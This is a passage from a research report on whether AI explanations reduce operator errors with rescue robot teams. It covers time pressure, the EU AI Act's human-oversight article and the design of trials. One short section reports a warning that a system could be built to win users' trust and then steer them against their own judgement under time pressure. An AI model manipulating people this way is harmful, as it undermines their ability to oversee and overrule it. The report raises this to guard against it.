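The experts moved about as often from right to wrong under time pressure as without it, 19 times in each case. What changed was the weight they gave to the advice, which the researchers calculated as

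weight = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

where *first* is the expert's own estimate and *final* is the one made with the AI. The weight is 0 if the expert ignores the advice and 1 if the expert adopts it completely. On average it rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it. For an expert who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40%, that is the difference between a final answer of about 30% and one of 31%.

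The effect is statistically significant but small. In the 38 cases where the AI had misled someone, the average error was larger under time pressure (27.8 points against 19.4). That difference could easily be chance, because each group had 19 cases and the errors varied widely.

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, found that the same 28 experts tended to follow the AI more closely when its estimate was close to their own mistaken one. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Time pressure increased reliance on the AI in general but seemed to weaken this effect.

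The same paper describes earlier research in which people deciding whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 used an AI's explanations to justify their first decision, but did not change their minds when the explanations contradicted it. An operator who believes the drone can manage alone might likewise read "the drone rescues the victim" and ignore the condition that follows.

### Money and the clock

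In an experiment with 302 people, Haduong and Smith studied explanations and pressure together. Participants judged whether a hotel review was genuine or fake, saw an AI's verdict and could then change their answer. Without AI, people judge only about 55% of such reviews correctly, and the AI's verdict was wrong in half the cases shown. One group received no explanations, another saw highlighted words, and the third read ChatGPT's explanations.

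Each participant did some reviews for a bonus of $0.50 per correct answer, some for the same bonus with a penalty of $0.80 per wrong answer, and some with the bonus available for only 30 seconds. The researchers measured how often people who were initially wrong accepted correct advice, and how often people who were initially right resisted wrong advice.

ChatGPT's explanations improved both measures without the added pressure, but pressure cancelled the gains. The time limit had the strongest effect. People used about 20 of their 30 seconds on average, and those with written explanations did significantly worse on both measures. One participant wrote of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it."

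Under time pressure, participants were less likely both to resist wrong advice and to accept correct advice. Haduong and Smith conclude that time pressure made people rely more on the AI, but people who relied on it more would also have accepted more correct advice. Hurried reading may explain both results better, since participants had less time to work out whether the AI's reason made sense and so used it less well.

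The penalty made people spend 40% longer on their first decision but had little effect on their accuracy. In the maze study, however, a larger bonus reduced overreliance. Extra effort may have helped there because a careful person can trace a route through a maze and find the wall, whereas studying a hotel review for longer reveals little if people don't know what a fake looks like. Operators at a disaster site already have strong reasons to be careful, so telling them to take more care will help only if the display gives them something they can check.

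### People who mean harm

Explanations of what a robot team is doing, and what it depends on, also inform people who want to obstruct the robots or turn them to another purpose. Better-calibrated trust does not prevent this. The usual precautions are to restrict who can see the explanations, record the questions people ask, and show people only what their role requires.

The designer could also be the one who means harm. Haduong and Smith warn that someone could build a system to win people's trust and then lead them to agree with it against their own judgement, and that a time limit could make this easier. Ten of their participants reported relying on the AI more after its first few verdicts matched their own.

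### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Under the current text, published in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able, as far as is appropriate, to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when something goes wrong
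- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override it
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely.

Explanations of a robot team could help operators understand the team and interpret its output. However, the article does not require any particular kind of explanation, and a persuasive one could make the output easier to interpret while increasing automation bias. Being aware of this bias may not be enough to prevent it. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which people treated agreement between non-independent sources as confirmation, even after the researchers had told them to count only independent support.

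Article 14 also covers risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act's definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 14 Human oversight*, is use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Sending warehouse robots into a burning building could qualify. An operator who relies too much on rescue robots during a rescue is misusing them in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, but may still be using them for their intended purpose. The Act deals with that operator mainly through its clause on automation bias.

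The requirements were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by the product laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

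The same regulation removed machinery, which includes many robots, from the direct scope of Article 14. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the separate rules on machinery, to apply by 2 August 2028. Those rules would then set the oversight duties for makers of rescue robots that count as machinery.

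## What evidence would show that explanations reduce errors

Researchers can test each step between an explanation and a better decision separately.

| Step | A test of it |
|---|---|
| The explanation matches what the robots do | Run new simulations and count how often the stated robots, tasks and order occur |
| The operator reads it in time | Log when the operator opens it and how much time is left |
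| The operator understands it | Remove it, then ask questions about the team |
| The operator can predict the robots | Pause the mission without warning and ask what they will do next |
| The prediction changes an order | Put operators with and without the explanation in the same situation and compare their orders |
| The new order is better | Plant faults in the robots' plans, then count mistakes, harm and seconds |

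The surveys of team explanations tested whether people understood an explanation while it was still on the screen. An explanation that fails this test is hardly worth testing further, since using it to make decisions depends on understanding it. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because people who can answer questions about an explanation may not use it when making a decision.

### Answering questions and making decisions

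*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a proxy task with actual decision-making. A proxy task is an artificial task that stands in for the real one, such as predicting an AI's answer from its explanation. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 102 people judged the meals themselves, most of them with the AI's advice.

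The AI explained itself either with four similar meals or with a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

| Measure | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct answers | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Judging the meal: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Judging the meal: trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |

Accuracy on the proxy task did not differ between the two styles of explanation. When people made the decision themselves, they overcame the AI's mistakes much more often with explanations that showed similar meals than with those that listed ingredients, yet they trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients.

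Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from attention. People have to study the AI's explanation to predict what it will do, but they can judge a meal by accepting its advice and skipping the explanation. In a third study, 11 people judged meals while thinking aloud, and their preferences resembled those from the proxy task, perhaps because talking made them study the explanations more closely. A trial with operators should therefore not ask them to think aloud.

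The two experiments used different people and slightly different wording. The explanation styles differed in accuracy only when the AI was wrong, but those cases matter most to an operator. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. These results show that a proxy task can mislead, though not that it always does.

### Why ratings are weak evidence

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman with four different goals, including losing a life as quickly as possible. A hundred people saw four kinds of explanation and had to pick the agent's goal from the four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

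| Explanation | Correct | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Picture highlighting what influenced the action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but they answered little more than half as many questions correctly with it. When they were "very confident" in an answer based on that description, they were right only 21% of the time. Operators who feel sure of a wrong answer are unlikely to look further. People gave the reward forecast the lowest ratings, but their answers with it were the second most accurate.

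Many evaluations rely on evidence too weak to show that explanations reduce errors. According to *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), only 0.7% of papers on explainable AI tested their claims with people. Many of those tests asked little more than whether participants found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse explanation.

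In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) recommend measuring what people do. For people working with agents, they propose measuring the task score, how often team members get in each other's way, and the time taken. They acknowledge that response times are noisy and that a team can do well without any explanation, and they recommend including a group that gets none. They would keep participants' ratings as a supplement, since these can show whether people are likely to adopt a system.

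### An experiment that would be enough

Participants should be people who do the job, such as fire officers, with enough practice to know the controls and what the robots can normally do. In a simulated mission, the robots propose a series of plans, one in five of which has a fault. The operator has perhaps 20 seconds to approve or change each plan while also watching the other robots.

Someone other than the explanation's designers should choose the faults. Otherwise the trial may contain only faults that the explanation exposes well, such as a robot going alone to a task that needs two. The trial should also include faults that the method is likely to miss, such as a low battery when battery level is not one of the map's features, or a staircase that is blocked but was clear in every simulation. In some cases the explanation should be wrong.

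Every operator sees the map and the proposed plan. The rest of the display depends on the condition:

| Condition | What the display adds |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing |
| Advice only | A recommendation to approve or change the plan |
| Uninformative explanation | The same recommendation, with a true sentence that has no bearing on the decision |
| Real explanation | The same recommendation, with the reasons |

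Giving operators advice without an explanation measures the effect of the recommendation. If operators do better with the real explanation than with an uninformative one, they must be using its content. Comparing the real explanation with advice alone cannot establish this, because any extra text may make people slow down or feel reassured.

Some evidence suggests that an uninformative explanation can have a large effect. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. The two estimates are close enough that the real highlights may have added little or nothing.

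A less demanding design is to reveal the information in stages. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) does this to separate the effect of an AI's prediction from that of its explanation. But an operator may not have time for the stages. If operators must commit to an answer before they see the advice, that requirement may also reduce overreliance by itself, as cognitive forcing did.

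For each decision, the researchers would record:

- whether the operator approved a faulty plan or rejected a sound one
- how much harm would follow
- how long the decision took.

Operators would rate their workload after each block of decisions. If an operator misses the deadline, the robots carry out their plan, so missing the deadline on a faulty plan should count as approving it. Leaving these cases out would make explanations that take too long to read look more effective than they are.

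The analysis should also test directly whether an explanation's effect differs between sound and faulty plans. In the used-car experiment, the effect was significant for correct advice but not for wrong advice, yet Mishra and colleagues found no significant difference between the two effects (*p* = 0.39).

### Speed and accuracy together

If one plan in five is faulty, an operator who approves every plan within two seconds is wrong 20% of the time. A careful operator who takes 20 seconds per plan, approving some faulty plans and rejecting some good ones, might also be wrong 20% of the time. Their error rates would be equal, and the operator who checks nothing would be ten times faster. A study can show the difference between them only if it reports decision time together with separate counts of the two kinds of error.

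Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, found that a deadline can change how people use the same display. Participants used logical rules to prescribe medicines to imaginary sick aliens. Some saw an AI's recommendation and explanation before deciding, and some saw them after making a first decision. Others saw no AI advice or a mixture of these conditions. In the experiment with 316 people, participants under time pressure answered faster and overrelied on the AI more often when they saw its advice first. This pattern did not appear without time pressure. Testing displays without a deadline could therefore lead designers to choose one that works badly in an emergency.

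The best experiment would test operators under several deadlines, because the effect of explanations may depend on how much time operators have. With 10 seconds to decide, an explanation might raise errors from 25% to 30% because operators spend the time reading, and with 40 seconds it might lower them from 15% to 10%. An experiment with a single deadline would find only one of these effects.

### How many operators

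Suppose the explanation is meant to cut wrong decisions from 20% to 15%. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard formula for comparing two proportions. If every decision is independent, the number needed in each condition is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.2 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.85] / 0.05² ≈ 902

The 0.05 is the improvement to be detected, and the bracket measures how much yes-or-no results vary by chance. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, so it will detect a real improvement of 0.05 four times out of five.

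But one operator's decisions tend to resemble each other, so researchers multiply this number by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of decisions per operator and *ρ* is the correlation between those decisions. With 20 decisions and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. Each condition then needs about 2,615 decisions, or 131 operators, which makes 524 operators for all four conditions.

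Asking each operator for more decisions helps less and less:

| Decisions per operator | Operators per condition |
|---|---|
| 10 | 172 |
| 20 | 131 |
| 40 | 111 |
| 100 | 99 |

At this correlation, researchers need at least 91 operators, however many decisions the operators make. If researchers compare the real explanation with each of the other three conditions and divide the 5% risk among the comparisons, they need about 175 operators per condition instead of 131.

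Approving a faulty plan is the most dangerous mistake, and it needs a separate sample-size calculation. The formula requires 384 independent faulty plans in each condition to detect a fall in the share approved from 50% to 40%. An operator who sees 20 plans meets only four faulty ones. With the same correlation, the design effect for four decisions is 1.3, so the experiment needs about 125 operators per condition.

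The same correction can weaken a published result. In the experiment with meals, people who saw advice with explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for people who saw advice alone (*p* = 0.02). The reported degrees of freedom match a test that treats all 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent. If each person's 24 answers had a correlation of 0.1 with one another, the test statistic would fall from 5.1 to about 1.5, below the roughly 3.8 needed for significance.

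Few studies are close to the required size. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found an average of 34.5 users per study. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a median of 20 participants for user studies at CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) describes a survey of 220 user studies of explainable AI, most of which did not justify their sample size.

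*Explanation Navigator* (2026) did calculate its sample size in advance, assuming a medium-sized effect and arriving at 53 people per condition. Under the assumptions above, a study with 53 operators per condition could detect a fall in the error rate from 20% to about 12%, while one with 20 could detect only a fall to about 8%. Studies of these sizes would usually miss smaller improvements, such as a fall from 20% to 15%, which would prevent a quarter of all errors.

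### Using each operator more than once

An experiment needs fewer people if each operator works under every condition, because researchers can then compare operators with themselves. *Understanding the cluster randomised crossover design* gives a multiplier for two conditions of

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* − *mη*

where *m* is now the number of decisions per operator in each condition, and *η* is the correlation between one operator's decisions in different conditions. If *η* is also 0.1, the multiplier is 0.9 and 41 operators are enough. If *η* is 0.05, it is 1.9 and the experiment needs 86. The formula applies to averages and two conditions, so these numbers are only a rough guide for four conditions, in which each operator would make 80 decisions.

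One condition may affect the next. Operators who have read the real explanations will still know what they learned about the robots when the explanations are gone. Swaroop and colleagues saw a similar effect in an experiment with 159 people, whose behaviour under time pressure stayed much the same after the timer was removed. A reasonable compromise is to randomise the order of the three conditions with advice and give the condition without explanations to a separate group.

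### The most an explanation could add

Before paying for any of this, researchers can calculate how much room there is for improvement. Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each situation occurs and always chooses the action with the highest expected score. If *v* is what the decision-maker sees, *a* an action, *s* the true state of affairs and *u* the score, the ideal result is

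*R* = E*ᵥ* [ maxₐ E( *u*(*a*, *s*) | *v* ) ]

where E means the average over everything that might happen.

In an invented example, approving a sound plan earns 1 point, approving a faulty one loses 2, and changing the plan scores 0. Four in five plans are sound. Someone who uses the available information perfectly can detect half of the faults.

| Decision-maker | Sound plans approved | Faulty plans approved | Points per plan |
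|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Operators without explanations | 90% | 60% | 0.48 |
| Operators with explanations | 90% | 50% | 0.52 |
| Ideal decision-maker | 100% | 50% | 0.60 |

Someone who would otherwise approve everything can gain at most 0.20 points from the available information. Operators already gain 0.08 of that without explanations, so an explanation can add at most 0.12. This one adds 0.04, a third of that. Guo and colleagues call the 0.20 the theoretic value of the explanation, the 0.12 its human-complementary value and the 0.04 its behavioural value. For the human-complementary value, they also let the ideal decision-maker correct any consistent bias in people's decisions, which makes no difference here.

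Guo and colleagues recommend a pilot without explanations to measure the gap. If operators already scored 0.58, a trial with hundreds of people would be a waste. In the experiment on beer and book reviews, the explanations added almost no useful information beyond what people's own judgements already reflected. Guo and colleagues argue that researchers could have predicted the lack of improvement.

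An explanation provably cannot help an ideal decision-maker if a program computes it entirely from information that person already has. It can only help real people, who overlook things. Explanations of robot teams can provide new information because they draw on simulations the operator has never seen, so the ideal decision-maker in the calculation should also have access to the simulation records.

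The method needs a score for every outcome, and people may disagree about how many needless delays equal one injury. Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation over a range of possible scores. If an explanation comes out ahead across the whole range, the disagreement does not affect the result.

### What the pooled experiments show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the analysis of 106 experiments that Mishra and colleagues cite. It measures differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of scores. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

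People and AI working together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55%, 73% and 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

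A trial with operators should also run the robots without an operator, which takes no participants. If the unsupervised team does better than operators with explanations, the explanations may still help the operators, but the operators are making the mission worse. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) makes a similar comparison and found that 30% of participants were more accurate than the AI when they saw only its prediction. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with persuasive ones.

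The evidence has since become more favourable to explanations. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35, from the 54 experiments that tested the AI alone), both by margins similar to before. This time, people gained more from the AI in experiments where it explained itself (*p* = 0.002).

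That result comes from comparing different experiments, which also differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems, so something other than the explanations may be responsible. Vaccaro and colleagues call it exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors they examined. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger gains over people alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished. The analysis excluded rule-based aids, which probably include the sentence templates of Boggess and colleagues.

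Experts may not benefit from explanations even where others do. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that expert dermatologists were no more accurate with advice and explanations than with advice alone. A method that combined the independent judgements of people and AI raised the dermatologists' accuracy by 3 percentage points. A robot team's designers could test a similar method by having the operator and a checking program judge each plan separately and flagging any plan on which they disagree.

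### Costly trials and rare failures

*XRL-Bench* (2024), a set of tests for explanations of learned agents, measures whether an explanation is stable and faithful to the agent. It leaves out human participants because studies with people take time and money, and because people tend to favour simple, persuasive explanations. That tendency is a good argument against relying on people's ratings, but not against trials with planted faults, where an explanation that persuades operators to approve faulty plans will do badly.

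Cost is a more serious objection. Buçinca and colleagues argue for realistic tasks but accept that these are expensive and could slow the field down. Few organisations could recruit 524 fire officers. But most explanations would never need the full trial. Simulations can show whether an explanation describes the robots accurately, a pilot can show whether operators have room to improve, and a survey can show whether they understand the explanation. An explanation would go on to the trial with planted faults only if it passed all three checks and a wrong decision could do serious harm. For warehouse robots, a small study of time and errors may be enough.

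Researchers need a simulator because serious faults are rare. If one plan in a thousand has a serious fault, they would have to observe 384,000 real decisions in each condition to see the 384 faulty plans in the calculation above. In a simulator, they can plant faults and show different operators the same situation without injuring anyone. They can also estimate the harm a decision would have caused by running the mission forward from that moment, a hundred times with the approved plan and a hundred times with the alternative.

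If researchers plant a fault in one of every five plans, operators will probably check more carefully than they would if they met one fault a year. Researchers could give some operators long stretches without faults, then compare how many faults they and the other operators catch afterwards. Even so, a session of a few hours cannot show what happens after months of reading explanations that were nearly always right. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, reviewed 133 studies of people working with agents and found that long-term improvement had received little attention.

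Incident records cover real operators over long periods, but they leave out the missions where nothing went wrong, so they can't show incident rates on their own. For example, 12 incidents in 600 missions with explanations is a rate of 2%, while 8 incidents in 200 missions without them is a rate of 4%, even though there were more incidents with explanations. Operators may also open an explanation mainly when a mission is already going badly, which would make explanations look harmful.

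To find out whether explanations reduce errors in daily work, an organisation would have to log every decision, including what was on the screen, whether the operator read it, what they ordered and what happened next. It could also randomly choose which shifts use the new display with explanations, as long as the old and new displays both meet its safety standard. Serious accidents would still be too rare to compare, but the logs would show how often operators overrule the robots and how often the operators are right. Real incidents are also a good source of faults to plant in simulator tests, since they include failures that no designer thought of.
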